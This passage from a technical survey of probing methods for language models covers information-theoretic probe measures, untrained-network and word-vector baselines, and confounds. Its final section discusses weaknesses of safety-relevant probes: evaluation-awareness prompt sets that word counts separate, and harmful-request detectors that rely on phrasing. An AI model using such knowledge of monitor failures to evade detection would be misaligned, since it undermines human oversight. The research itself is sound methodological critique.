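| 11–20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| All | | | 50 | | 110 |

After training on all 80 labels, both probes might reach the same accuracy. The random labels still take more than twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed more examples before it could predict them well. The online code therefore penalises slow learning, whereas the variational code penalises complicated weights.

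Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task on ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is the word's vector before the model adds any context. The table gives online code lengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
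| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to send, about 0.56 per tag against 0.10 for the real ones. Sending a tag without a probe would take 5.49 bits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the code for the random tags is still much longer.

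The variational code gave similar lengths at layer 1, 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk their probes by hand, but the training method Voita and Titov used for this code automatically removes units the probe doesn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 in the first layer and 35 in the second, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

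Code lengths were also more stable than accuracies. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and on layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%), but the code for layer 1 was always shorter. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings on layer 0. Code length favoured the real tags in all ten, while accuracy favoured them in only two. They conclude that researchers no longer need to search for the right settings. That conclusion is broader than the evidence, because all ten probes were MLPs with one or two hidden layers, trained on one task.

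Code length doesn't settle how ELMo's layers compare either. The real tags have a shorter code at layer 1, but the gap between random and real tags is larger at layer 2 (602 kilobits against 419), just as selectivity was. The gap is larger there because of the random tags again, which have a longer code at layer 2. The code length of the real tags is the relevant measure of how easily a probe can read parts of speech, and by that measure layer 1 is better.

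The online code doesn't transmit the probe's weights, but Voita and Titov estimate their description length by subtracting the final probe's loss on all the data from the total code length. This estimate was a heuristic until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained network's weights. The proof measures that length relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce, so the length depends on how the probe is trained.

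### Why the simplest probes prefer one-hot codes

Powerful probes can learn too much, but *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) shows that simply choosing the least powerful probe fails too. Three of the researchers had also worked on the mutual-information paper, and they now agreed that looking only for the best performance, which amounts to building a better tagger, reveals nothing about representations.

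They trained linear probes with a penalty on the nuclear norm, a measure of the overall size of the weight table, and varied the penalty's strength. They compared BERT with one-hot codes, in which each word has its own entry, set to 1 for that word and 0 for all others. These codes contain no information about context, meaning or grammar, but they gave higher tagging accuracy than BERT in all five languages tested when the probe had to be very simple.

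This is because the word itself is by far the best clue to its tag. Looking up each word in the labelled training data is enough to tag 86% of English test words correctly. A one-hot code contains only the word's identity, while BERT's vectors mix it with information about the context, which a more complex probe could use but a very simple one cannot.

The set-up exaggerates the effect. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained a vector for each one-hot code along with the probe, but the nuclear norm measures only the probe's own weights, so it leaves out what was learned in the vectors. This isn't the whole explanation, because they also report that with simple probes, random vectors that stayed fixed during training nearly always did better than BERT.

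One proposal is to report a range of probes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting the accuracy of these probes against their complexity gives a curve for each representation, called the Pareto frontier. The area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number. If one representation's curve lies above another's everywhere, that representation is better however a researcher weighs simplicity against accuracy.

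In tagging, the curves for fastText and one-hot codes were still above BERT's at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task, which a lookup table nearly solves, and suggest predicting whole dependency trees instead. On that task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also scored highest in three of the other four languages. The exception was Marathi, which had by far the smallest training set in the earlier eleven-language study. There, fastText scored 0.27 and BERT 0.25.

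### Usable information

Xu and colleagues took a different route and changed the definition of information. They start from a set of allowed predictors, V, which for probing might be all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about the tag is then the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = the minimum over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T | R)]

(Strictly it is the infimum, a value that the probes may only approach.) The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty:

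I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss without access to the representation. V must contain probes that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, it equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it is proportional to R².

In the earlier example, each vector is a corner of a square, labelled by whether its two entries have the same sign. If the four corners are equally likely, the uncertainty about the label without the vector is one bit. No linear probe can do better than predicting 50% every time, so the linear V-information is 0 bits. The product of the two entries is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so a linear probe given the product can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Multiplying the entries raises the usable information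 from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Decrypting a message does the same thing on a larger scale. If V contains only practical ways of classifying text, the encrypted message has almost no usable information about its topic, while the plain text has a lot. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, more precisely, that the inequality still holds, because the computation makes existing information more usable without creating any. The inequality is about mutual information, and V-information doesn't have to obey it.

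In the same way, each layer of a language model can increase the information usable by a linear probe. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on its estimation error that shrinks as the sample grows and as V becomes simpler.

This definition of usable information doesn't solve the problem of memorising, though. The random tags that a linear probe learns in a control task still count as usable information, because the definition depends only on whether some probe in V predicts well, not on how many examples it took to find that probe.

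### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as the word's context-free vector, from the score of the representation. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that this can penalise a representation unfairly. They give the example of a four-word sentence in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. A probe on context-free vectors has to give both occurrences the same tag, so it gets three of the four words right. Another representation could encode a word's tag only when it differs from the word's usual tag, and a probe on it would get one word right. Subtracting the baseline then gives 25% − 75% = −50 points, although the representation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

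Conditional probing gives the second probe both vectors. With B for the baseline and [B; R] for the two vectors joined end to end, the score is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same length. In the example, the combined probe gets all four words right, and the score is 100% − 75% = 25 points. If performance is measured by cross-entropy, the score estimates conditional V-information:

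I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

If probes had unlimited power, joining R and c(R) would make no difference, because R already determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues could therefore prove that their gain equals a conditional mutual information while still training separate probes on R and c(R). With limited probes, training on the joined vectors can give a different answer from training separate probes.

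Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that ELMo's first layer does better than its second at tagging because it gives easier access to word identity. On a coarse set of tags, subtracting the layer 0 baseline gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1's lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity explains about half of it. On a finer set of tags, the lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.01.

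In twelve-layer RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the fading part was what the word's initial vector already provided, while the information added by context lasted much deeper into the network. The choice of method made no difference for the names of people and places, or for whether a review is favourable.

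This approach also excludes much of the memorising that ordinary V-information counts. In a control task, the baseline vector already identifies the word, so a deeper layer should add little to what the probe can learn.

### What the researcher still has to choose

All of these measures still depend on the choice of probe. V-information requires a set of probes, V, and the four corners hold 0 bits or 1 bit depending on whether V includes probes with a hidden layer. Hewitt and colleagues consider this an advantage because they see the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the representation arranges the property. They deliberately don't say which V is correct. Hewitt accepts that what a network "knows" then depends partly on the methods people have for extracting it, and he suggests treating any successful extraction as a lower bound on what the network "knows".

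In the variational code, the main choice is the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues warn that researchers can always rig it to favour certain probes. For example, Alice and Bob could agree on a prior that gives a probability of one half to the exact weights of a tagger trained on another corpus. Sending those weights would then take a single bit, however complicated they are. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

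The online code needs no explicit prior, so it can compare probes of different kinds. But the result depends on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and how the data is divided into blocks, all of which favour some patterns over others. Pareto frontiers avoid fixing one level of complexity, but researchers still have to choose how to measure it. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues used the nuclear norm, the rank of the weight matrix and the ability to fit shuffled training labels, and noted that the choice affects how much linguistic structure researchers find.

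The measures also differ in whether they reflect how much training data a probe needs. Suppose a linear probe can eventually read a property equally well from two models, but needs 1,000 examples for one and 100,000 for the other. The V-information is the same for both, but the online code is longer for the model that needs more examples. A researcher who wants to know whether a later linear layer could read the property needs V-information. Online code length is more useful to someone who suspects that the probe is memorising its training labels.

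Many researchers still rely on probe accuracy. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the usual probe as a lightweight, typically linear classifier whose accuracy is used as a proxy for how accessible the information is. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites arguments by Hewitt and Liang and by Pimentel and colleagues to explain why some researchers prefer information-theoretic measures.

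The measures of effort are also used, sometimes outside probing. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use an online code to judge methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer. They train a classifier on the highlighting scores to predict whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory, and report the code length in bits per example. They added this measure to mutual information, which doesn't account for complexity and is prone to overfitting. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses V-information because it puts a wide range of comparisons on one scale.

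*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on conditional probing by placing a probe's score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor works like the baseline of Hewitt and colleagues, except that the researcher chooses it to suit the scientific question and need not take it from a layer of the model. The ceiling is how well the full input predicts the property.

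## How much can be decoded from an untrained network, or from the words alone?

One possible baseline is a probe's score on an untrained network, which has the architecture of a language model but random weights, so it can't have learned anything about grammar or geography. Another is the score of a probe given only the input text, as word counts, letters or fixed word vectors. Both scores can be high enough to change how we interpret a probing result.

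### Why random weights keep the words

Take the vectors x and x′ of two different words and multiply both by a matrix W with m rows, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. On average, the squared distance between them stays the same:

E‖Wx − Wx′‖² = ‖x − x′‖²

If the entries are normally distributed, the typical deviation from this average is a fraction √(2/m) of the squared distance, or about 2% for m = 4,096. Words with distinct vectors therefore remain distinct, and a probe can learn their new arrangement from its training labels.

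Some of the context survives too. A recurrent network computes each state, h_t, from the current word and the previous state. Without its nonlinear parts, the rule is h_t = Wx_t + Uh_{t−1}, where U is a second random matrix. Substituting the rule into itself gives

h_t = Wx_t + UWx_{t−1} + U²Wx_{t−2} + …

Each earlier word passes through a different matrix, so a probe can distinguish the previous word from the one before it. If U is small, words contribute less the further back they are.

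A transformer mixes words through attention, which takes weighted averages of their vectors. When the network's parameters are small and random, these averages weight the words nearly equally. In a model that reads from left to right, a word's vector after one layer is roughly its own vector plus a randomly transformed mean of the vectors so far. That mean contains little information about word order. But the next layer averages vectors that already depend on what came before each word, so its output contains some information about order.

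A probe that can read a word and its neighbours can learn a lot of grammar from its own training labels, for instance that "record" is a noun when it follows "the".

### Tagging with an untrained network

Conneau and colleagues had already used untrained networks as a baseline for sentence vectors. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, applied the baseline to single words and investigated why it did so well. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to model language, translate, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce the input, and left another LSTM at its random starting weights. They then trained MLP probes to predict each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 finer categories that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

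The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best layer of each network. The language model was trained on 63 million sentences. The last column gives the accuracy of a lookup table that assigns each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Task | Probe training data | Language model | Untrained network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
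| | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| | 1% | 94.8 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

The language model beats the untrained network on parts of speech by only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the labels, but by 15 points when it is trained on 1% of them. With 1%, the untrained network also does worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe on the untrained network memorises combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags, which takes many examples.

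To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to name a nearby word from a single hidden state. The probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. Because the trained networks were better at tagging even though they gave the probe less information about which words were nearby, Zhang and Bowman conclude that training had taught them real grammatical features. That is a fair inference about the difference between the networks, but it doesn't show how much of the 96.9% the probe could have reached by memorising.

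A trained network can also score below an untrained one. A probe trained on all the labels tagged words more accurately from an untrained network than from any network trained to reproduce its input, though with 1% of the labels the untrained network did worse than all of them. Training can evidently discard details about neighbouring words that a probe with enough labels could have used.

Researchers had found that the first layer of a translation model was better than the second for tagging parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network showed the same pattern, with 93.8% accuracy from the first layer and 90.3% from the second, so the architecture alone can produce it.

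### Transformers before their first training step

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, ran linear probes at 32 points in the training of Pythia-6.9B, starting before the first step. One task was to identify an indirect object. In a typical prompt, Lisa and Jane are introduced, Jane waits, and the text ends after "Lisa gave the ring to". The probe predicts whether the recipient is the first or the second person named. Each prompt has a partner with the same words in a different order and the opposite answer, so the probe can't use word counts to find the answer.

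He and colleagues wanted to show that hidden states contain the answer before the model can output it. But their probe scored 0.928 before any training, where chance is 0.5. It could not have done this by memorising pairs of names, because they kept prompts with the same pair together when they split the data. They conclude that, for this task, the early gap between probe and output can't be due entirely to learning.

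The baseline was very different for subject–verb agreement. One set of prompts included phrases such as "The judge by the street", where the next word could be "appears" or "appear". A linear probe scored 0.43 at initialisation, slightly below chance, so random mixing doesn't explain any later success on this task. One task's baseline may not hold for another, even in the same network.

Other learned decoders need the same check. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to rebuild each activation from a small number of active units, called latents, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept the language model uses. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a second language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes an explanation. In a common test, called fuzzing, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked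 and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are in the right places, and good explanations give a high score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies at initialisation and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word got a different vector each time it appeared.

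For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest model did relatively worse. Earlier work also found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, so the overlap isn't universal.

An autoencoder may find structure in a random network because that structure was already in the input. Suppose a word vector x is a sum of a few active concepts, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. A random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same few concepts in new directions, so an autoencoder can still recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

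The latents did differ between random and trained networks. In random networks, most responded to only one or a few tokens. One latent in a randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the automatic explanation described it as responding to nouns for people or bodies with authority over something. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that the latents reflect anything the model learned, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

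### Baselines without a network

Simpler baselines also remove the context. Two examples are the lookup table in Zhang and Bowman's experiment and the embedding layer, which is layer 0 in the ELMo experiments. When trained on all the labels, a probe on the untrained network's random embeddings tagged 90.2% of words correctly, almost exactly the lookup table's score. A probe on the trained embeddings reached at most about 90.6%. As with the coin tosses, a probe can reach about this accuracy with any vectors that identify the word.

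Static word vectors, such as those from fastText, GloVe and Word2Vec, carry more information because they are trained on which words tend to occur near each other in a large corpus. Averaging the vectors of a text gives a bag-of-words baseline, which ignores word order. A probe on these vectors measures how much can be predicted from fixed associations between words, without any processing of the text. This differs from probing an untrained network, because the vectors are themselves a product of training.

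### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something closer to a model of the world. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people, artworks and news events, then trained linear probes on the activation at each name's last token to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The world dataset alone had 39,585 places.

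Gurnee and Tegmark found high scores on most of the datasets, and MLP probes with 256 hidden units raised them only slightly. The predictions for held-out places form a recognisable world map. They conclude that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also saw a way in which this could mislead. A model might merely have one feature for each country, with no geometry connecting them. If g_c is 1 for a place in country c and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can compute

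latitude = the sum over countries of (average latitude of c) × g_c

It would put every place at the centre of its country, and the map would exist only in the probe's weights.

Gurnee and Tegmark checked the probe by leaving one country at a time out of its training data. The error for each place is the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe often placed unseen countries in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 to 0.119). For places in New York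 City, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random guessing.

### What the names alone reveal

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had already recovered the relative locations of cities from the way their names occur in text. Liétard and colleagues later found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that this earlier work covered only a few hundred cities and either found weak correlations or used small models. They didn't test static word vectors such as Word2Vec on their own, much larger datasets.

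Two studies from 2026 supplied the missing baselines. *How High Is 0.6?* uses only a name's spelling, represented as counts of every run of two to four characters. The table compares R² for this baseline with Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes.

| Dataset | Spelling | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
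| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Artworks and entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Spelling predicts location this well partly because some names include the location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The models still predict far better than spelling for places in the world or the US. For New York City, the smaller model does worse than spelling and the larger one is within the baseline's margin of error. The larger model may score better than the smaller one there simply because it is better at using borough names and numbers, though Gurnee and Tegmark had taken its better score as a hint that very large models might eventually form detailed maps of cities.

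Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced Llama-2's activations with static vectors. Some were averages of the vectors for the words in a name. Others came from Wikipedia2Vec, which also has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes places that share a name. The table covers the places and historical figures that have an article vector. The third column shows the correlation between true and predicted positions after subtracting each country's average. Paired numbers are for latitude and longitude.

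| Representation | R², places | Correlation within countries | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | .48 / .55 | .07 / .05 | 3,480 km | .54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | .61 / .66 | .13 / .09 | 2,879 km | .65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | .79 / .79 | .25 / .11 | 2,448 km | .80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .77 / .81 | .21 / .13 | 1,192 km | .74 |
| Llama-2-7B | .89 / .90 | .36 / .24 | 758 km | .82 |

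These scores can reflect mundane associations. For example, names of eastern places have GloVe vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's remaining advantage lies mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting that each place lies at the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy can't settle whether language models have a map.

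That conclusion is sound, but the language models compare better on some other figures than they do on R². The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. They also have an advantage over Pythia, because someone has already matched each vector to the right place and because the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

The low correlations within countries also understate what the activations contain. A probe trained to minimise total error mostly learns to separate countries, because nearly all the variation is between them. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict and trained a new probe, the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after also removing what the static vectors could predict. Llama-2's activations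 therefore contain some information about location within countries that a linear map from GloVe vectors doesn't account for.

Barenholtz also left out whole continents. Every representation then predicted coordinates less accurately than always guessing the average. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, almost halfway round the globe. This is a harder test than leaving out a country, whose neighbours share much of its vocabulary, but it is also a harsh one because the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data. The language models did have an advantage on dates. With whole periods held out, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested were below zero.

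### How to read the margin

If the architecture, probe and data are the same, a higher score on the trained network than on the untrained one is due to training. The size of the margin still depends on the set-up. In the tagging experiment, it was 3 or 15 points, depending on how many labels the probe had. The margin can also depend on how the random weights are chosen. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, copies whose random weights matched the trained weights in size resembled the trained model more than copies at initialisation did.

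When a probe is more accurate on a model's representations than on static word vectors, we can't credit the difference to training as we could with an untrained network, because static vectors are also trained on text. The difference may come from the model's processing of context, but it may also come from a larger training corpus or longer vectors.

A high baseline does not prove that the trained model lacks the property. Suppose a model stored the exact coordinates of every place on Earth. Its R² for latitude would be 1, only 0.04 above the score for country averages, which can't place any two towns in the same country in the right order. The small margin would come from the dataset and the metric. Likewise, at most 7 points were left for training to add to the indirect-object probe, however well the trained model keeps track of who receives the ring. (Interventions need an untrained baseline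 too, because a flexible enough method can align even a random network with an algorithm.)

A more informative test uses examples on which the baseline fails, and banning the obvious words is not enough to produce them. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) derived emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories that were not allowed to name the emotion. Barenholtz tried averaged word vectors on 709 stories that another model had written under the same instructions. This method identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. A character who has lost a job and a marriage is easy to recognise as desperate from the vocabulary alone. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested scenarios in which a single quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same, so averaged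 word vectors provide almost no information for telling them apart.

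## Does the probe read the property, or something that goes along with it in the data?

A confound is a feature that goes along with the probed property in the data and that a probe can read in its place. For example, a researcher might want to test whether a language model represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The easiest way to get examples is to take each kind from a different collection, but the collections will also differ in length, topic and phrasing. A probe can then score well by reading any of these differences.

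Comparing a probe's performance on trained and untrained networks doesn't always expose a confound. For instance, training may teach a model to recognise the style of exam questions, so a probe that reads this style will do better on the trained network.

### Why random labels miss confounds

Suppose every harmful request in a dataset begins with "How to" and no harmless one does. A probe that reads only the first two words scores 100%. Its accuracy falls to 50% with shuffled labels, as any probe's would, so its selectivity is 50 points, the same as for a probe that reads harmfulness. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the confound as well as their link to the property.

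Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found such a confound in a set of 400 prompts that researchers use to score probes for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). A classifier given only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. (AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) The prompts labelled as tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the others were real user requests, so words such as "choice" indicated a test, and "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

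### Three types of reasoning from three benchmarks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a confound in many experiments on reasoning. Researchers usually take deduction, induction and abduction problems from different benchmarks, so the type of reasoning varies with the benchmark. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from observed cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of the evidence. Sahoo and colleagues deliberately kept the confound, using 250 items per type, and tested Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 40 layers.

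| Reasoning type | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0, logic problems | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI, choosing an explanation | 2 | 91.2% |

Linear probes were trained to predict the reasoning type from the representation of the last input token. At layer 32, the probe got 100% of held-out items right. None of 5,000 shuffles of the labels did as well.

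Sahoo and colleagues then tried to show that the probe was reading the format of the tasks. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%, but that was inevitable, because both probes had the same labels under different names. A probe trained only on the two benchmarks with four options was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. Their main test had four steps:

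1. Describe each item by its source benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response.
2. Fit a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the representation h from this description.
3. Subtract the prediction ĥ, leaving the residual r = h − ĥ.
4. Train a new probe on the residuals.

The new probe scored about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains all of the separation and that the model has no distinct representation of each reasoning type.

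### Removing the source removes the type

That conclusion doesn't follow, because all the deductive items come from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC and all the abductive ones from αNLI. The reasoning type therefore predicts everything the source does, equally well, so subtracting what the source predicts also subtracts what the reasoning type predicts.

A model could have an entry devoted to reasoning type, equal to 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. An ordinary linear regression could predict this entry exactly from the source benchmark, leaving a residual of 0 for every item. A probe on the residual would do no better than chance, so the model would appear not to represent reasoning type even though it represents it perfectly.

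The same thing happens however the model represents the type. With ordinary regression, the residuals average to zero within each benchmark, and so within each reasoning type. Start a linear probe with all its weights W at zero and its biases set to match the share of each type. The slope of its training loss with respect to the weights for type k is then

(share of type k) × (sum of all residuals) − (sum of the residuals for type k) = 0.

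The loss is convex, so this is its minimum. The best linear probe ignores the residuals and makes the same prediction for every item, which gives 33.3% accuracy with three equally common types. Ridge regression with a small penalty gives nearly the same result. In cross-validation, the averages within each training portion are not exactly zero, but these small differences don't help predict the types of the held-out items.

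Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. But only the abductive items have two options, so removing the number of options would also remove the average difference between abduction and the other types. LogiQA and ARC would also still differ in topic and vocabulary, so a high score on the residuals would be as hard to interpret as the original 100%.

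The experiment shows that a design with one benchmark per reasoning type cannot separate the reasoning type from the benchmark the examples came from, which is a serious problem for studies that rely on it. It is still unknown whether Qwen3-14B represents reasoning types.

One of the reported figures also looks wrong. Sahoo and colleagues say that a classifier given only the number of options predicted the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy, and they take this as confirmation that the number of options is an easy clue. But a classifier would score 33.3% by guessing or by giving the same answer every time. One that answers "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four gets 500 of the 750 items right, or 66.7%. The error doesn't affect the main test, where the source already determines the number of options.

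Their two other experiments don't settle the question. In one, they shifted the model's representations in the direction from one type's average to another's while it worked on problems it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random shifts of the same size. Five of the 20 random shifts did at least as well, giving p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. But they used at most 15 problems, so the difference is little more than one answer, and a test this small could easily miss a real effect.

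In the other experiment, they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description was that of the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they call only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance. But with over 600 responses, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance. The match may still come from the benchmarks' vocabulary, so the result isn't good evidence that the model reasons in distinct ways, nor is it evidence that the model uses a uniform strategy.

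### When a control produces the null result

Before running a control, a researcher can work out what score to expect if the model does represent the property. In the reasoning study, the control would have scored at chance, a null result, whether or not the model represented the property.

Regressing out a confound removes less of the property when the two are only partly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, a linear regression on the confound leaves 1 − ρ² of the property's variance, which is 75% for a correlation of 0.5, 19% for 0.9, and 0% for 1.

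Brain imaging researchers have the same problem when they predict a trait from scans. Men and women differ in strength, for example, so a model that predicts strength may be relying on sex differences. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes training only on men and women matched for strength as an alternative to regression, but this discards much of the data at the high and low ends. Matching is impossible in the reasoning study because each benchmark supplies only one type.

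### Comparing the probe with the words

A more direct check is to train a classifier on surface features, such as word counts, and see whether the probe beats it. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. When the harmful requests came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, the probes scored above 98%, while simple classifiers based on single words and short word sequences mostly scored above 95%.

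They also had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". For one model, Gemma-3-4b, a probe that had flagged 99.0% of the original requests as harmful classified only 24.4% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probe classified 82.7% correctly. It had evidently relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests.

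This finding is about the probe. The model may still represent harm. When phrasing and harm go together in the training data, training gives the probe no basis for using one rather than the other. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues mathematically that it is hard to train any classifier that doesn't use correlated features.

Better training data can make the words in a prompt less useful for predicting its label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests (how to kill a Python process) share alarming words with unsafe ones (how to kill a person). Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. Across four models, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728.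 The probes were therefore using information that this classifier could not get from the text.

Tsatsos then tried the same probes on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench. The probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They had apparently learned, in part, to detect whether a request sounds harmful.

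Probes can also remain clearly better than classifiers trained on word statistics when tested on new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that such a classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

### When the surface baseline is too weak

The reliability of the comparison depends on how good the surface classifier is. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines this problem in probes for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. These probes learn to separate suspect questions from reference questions the model has presumably not seen.

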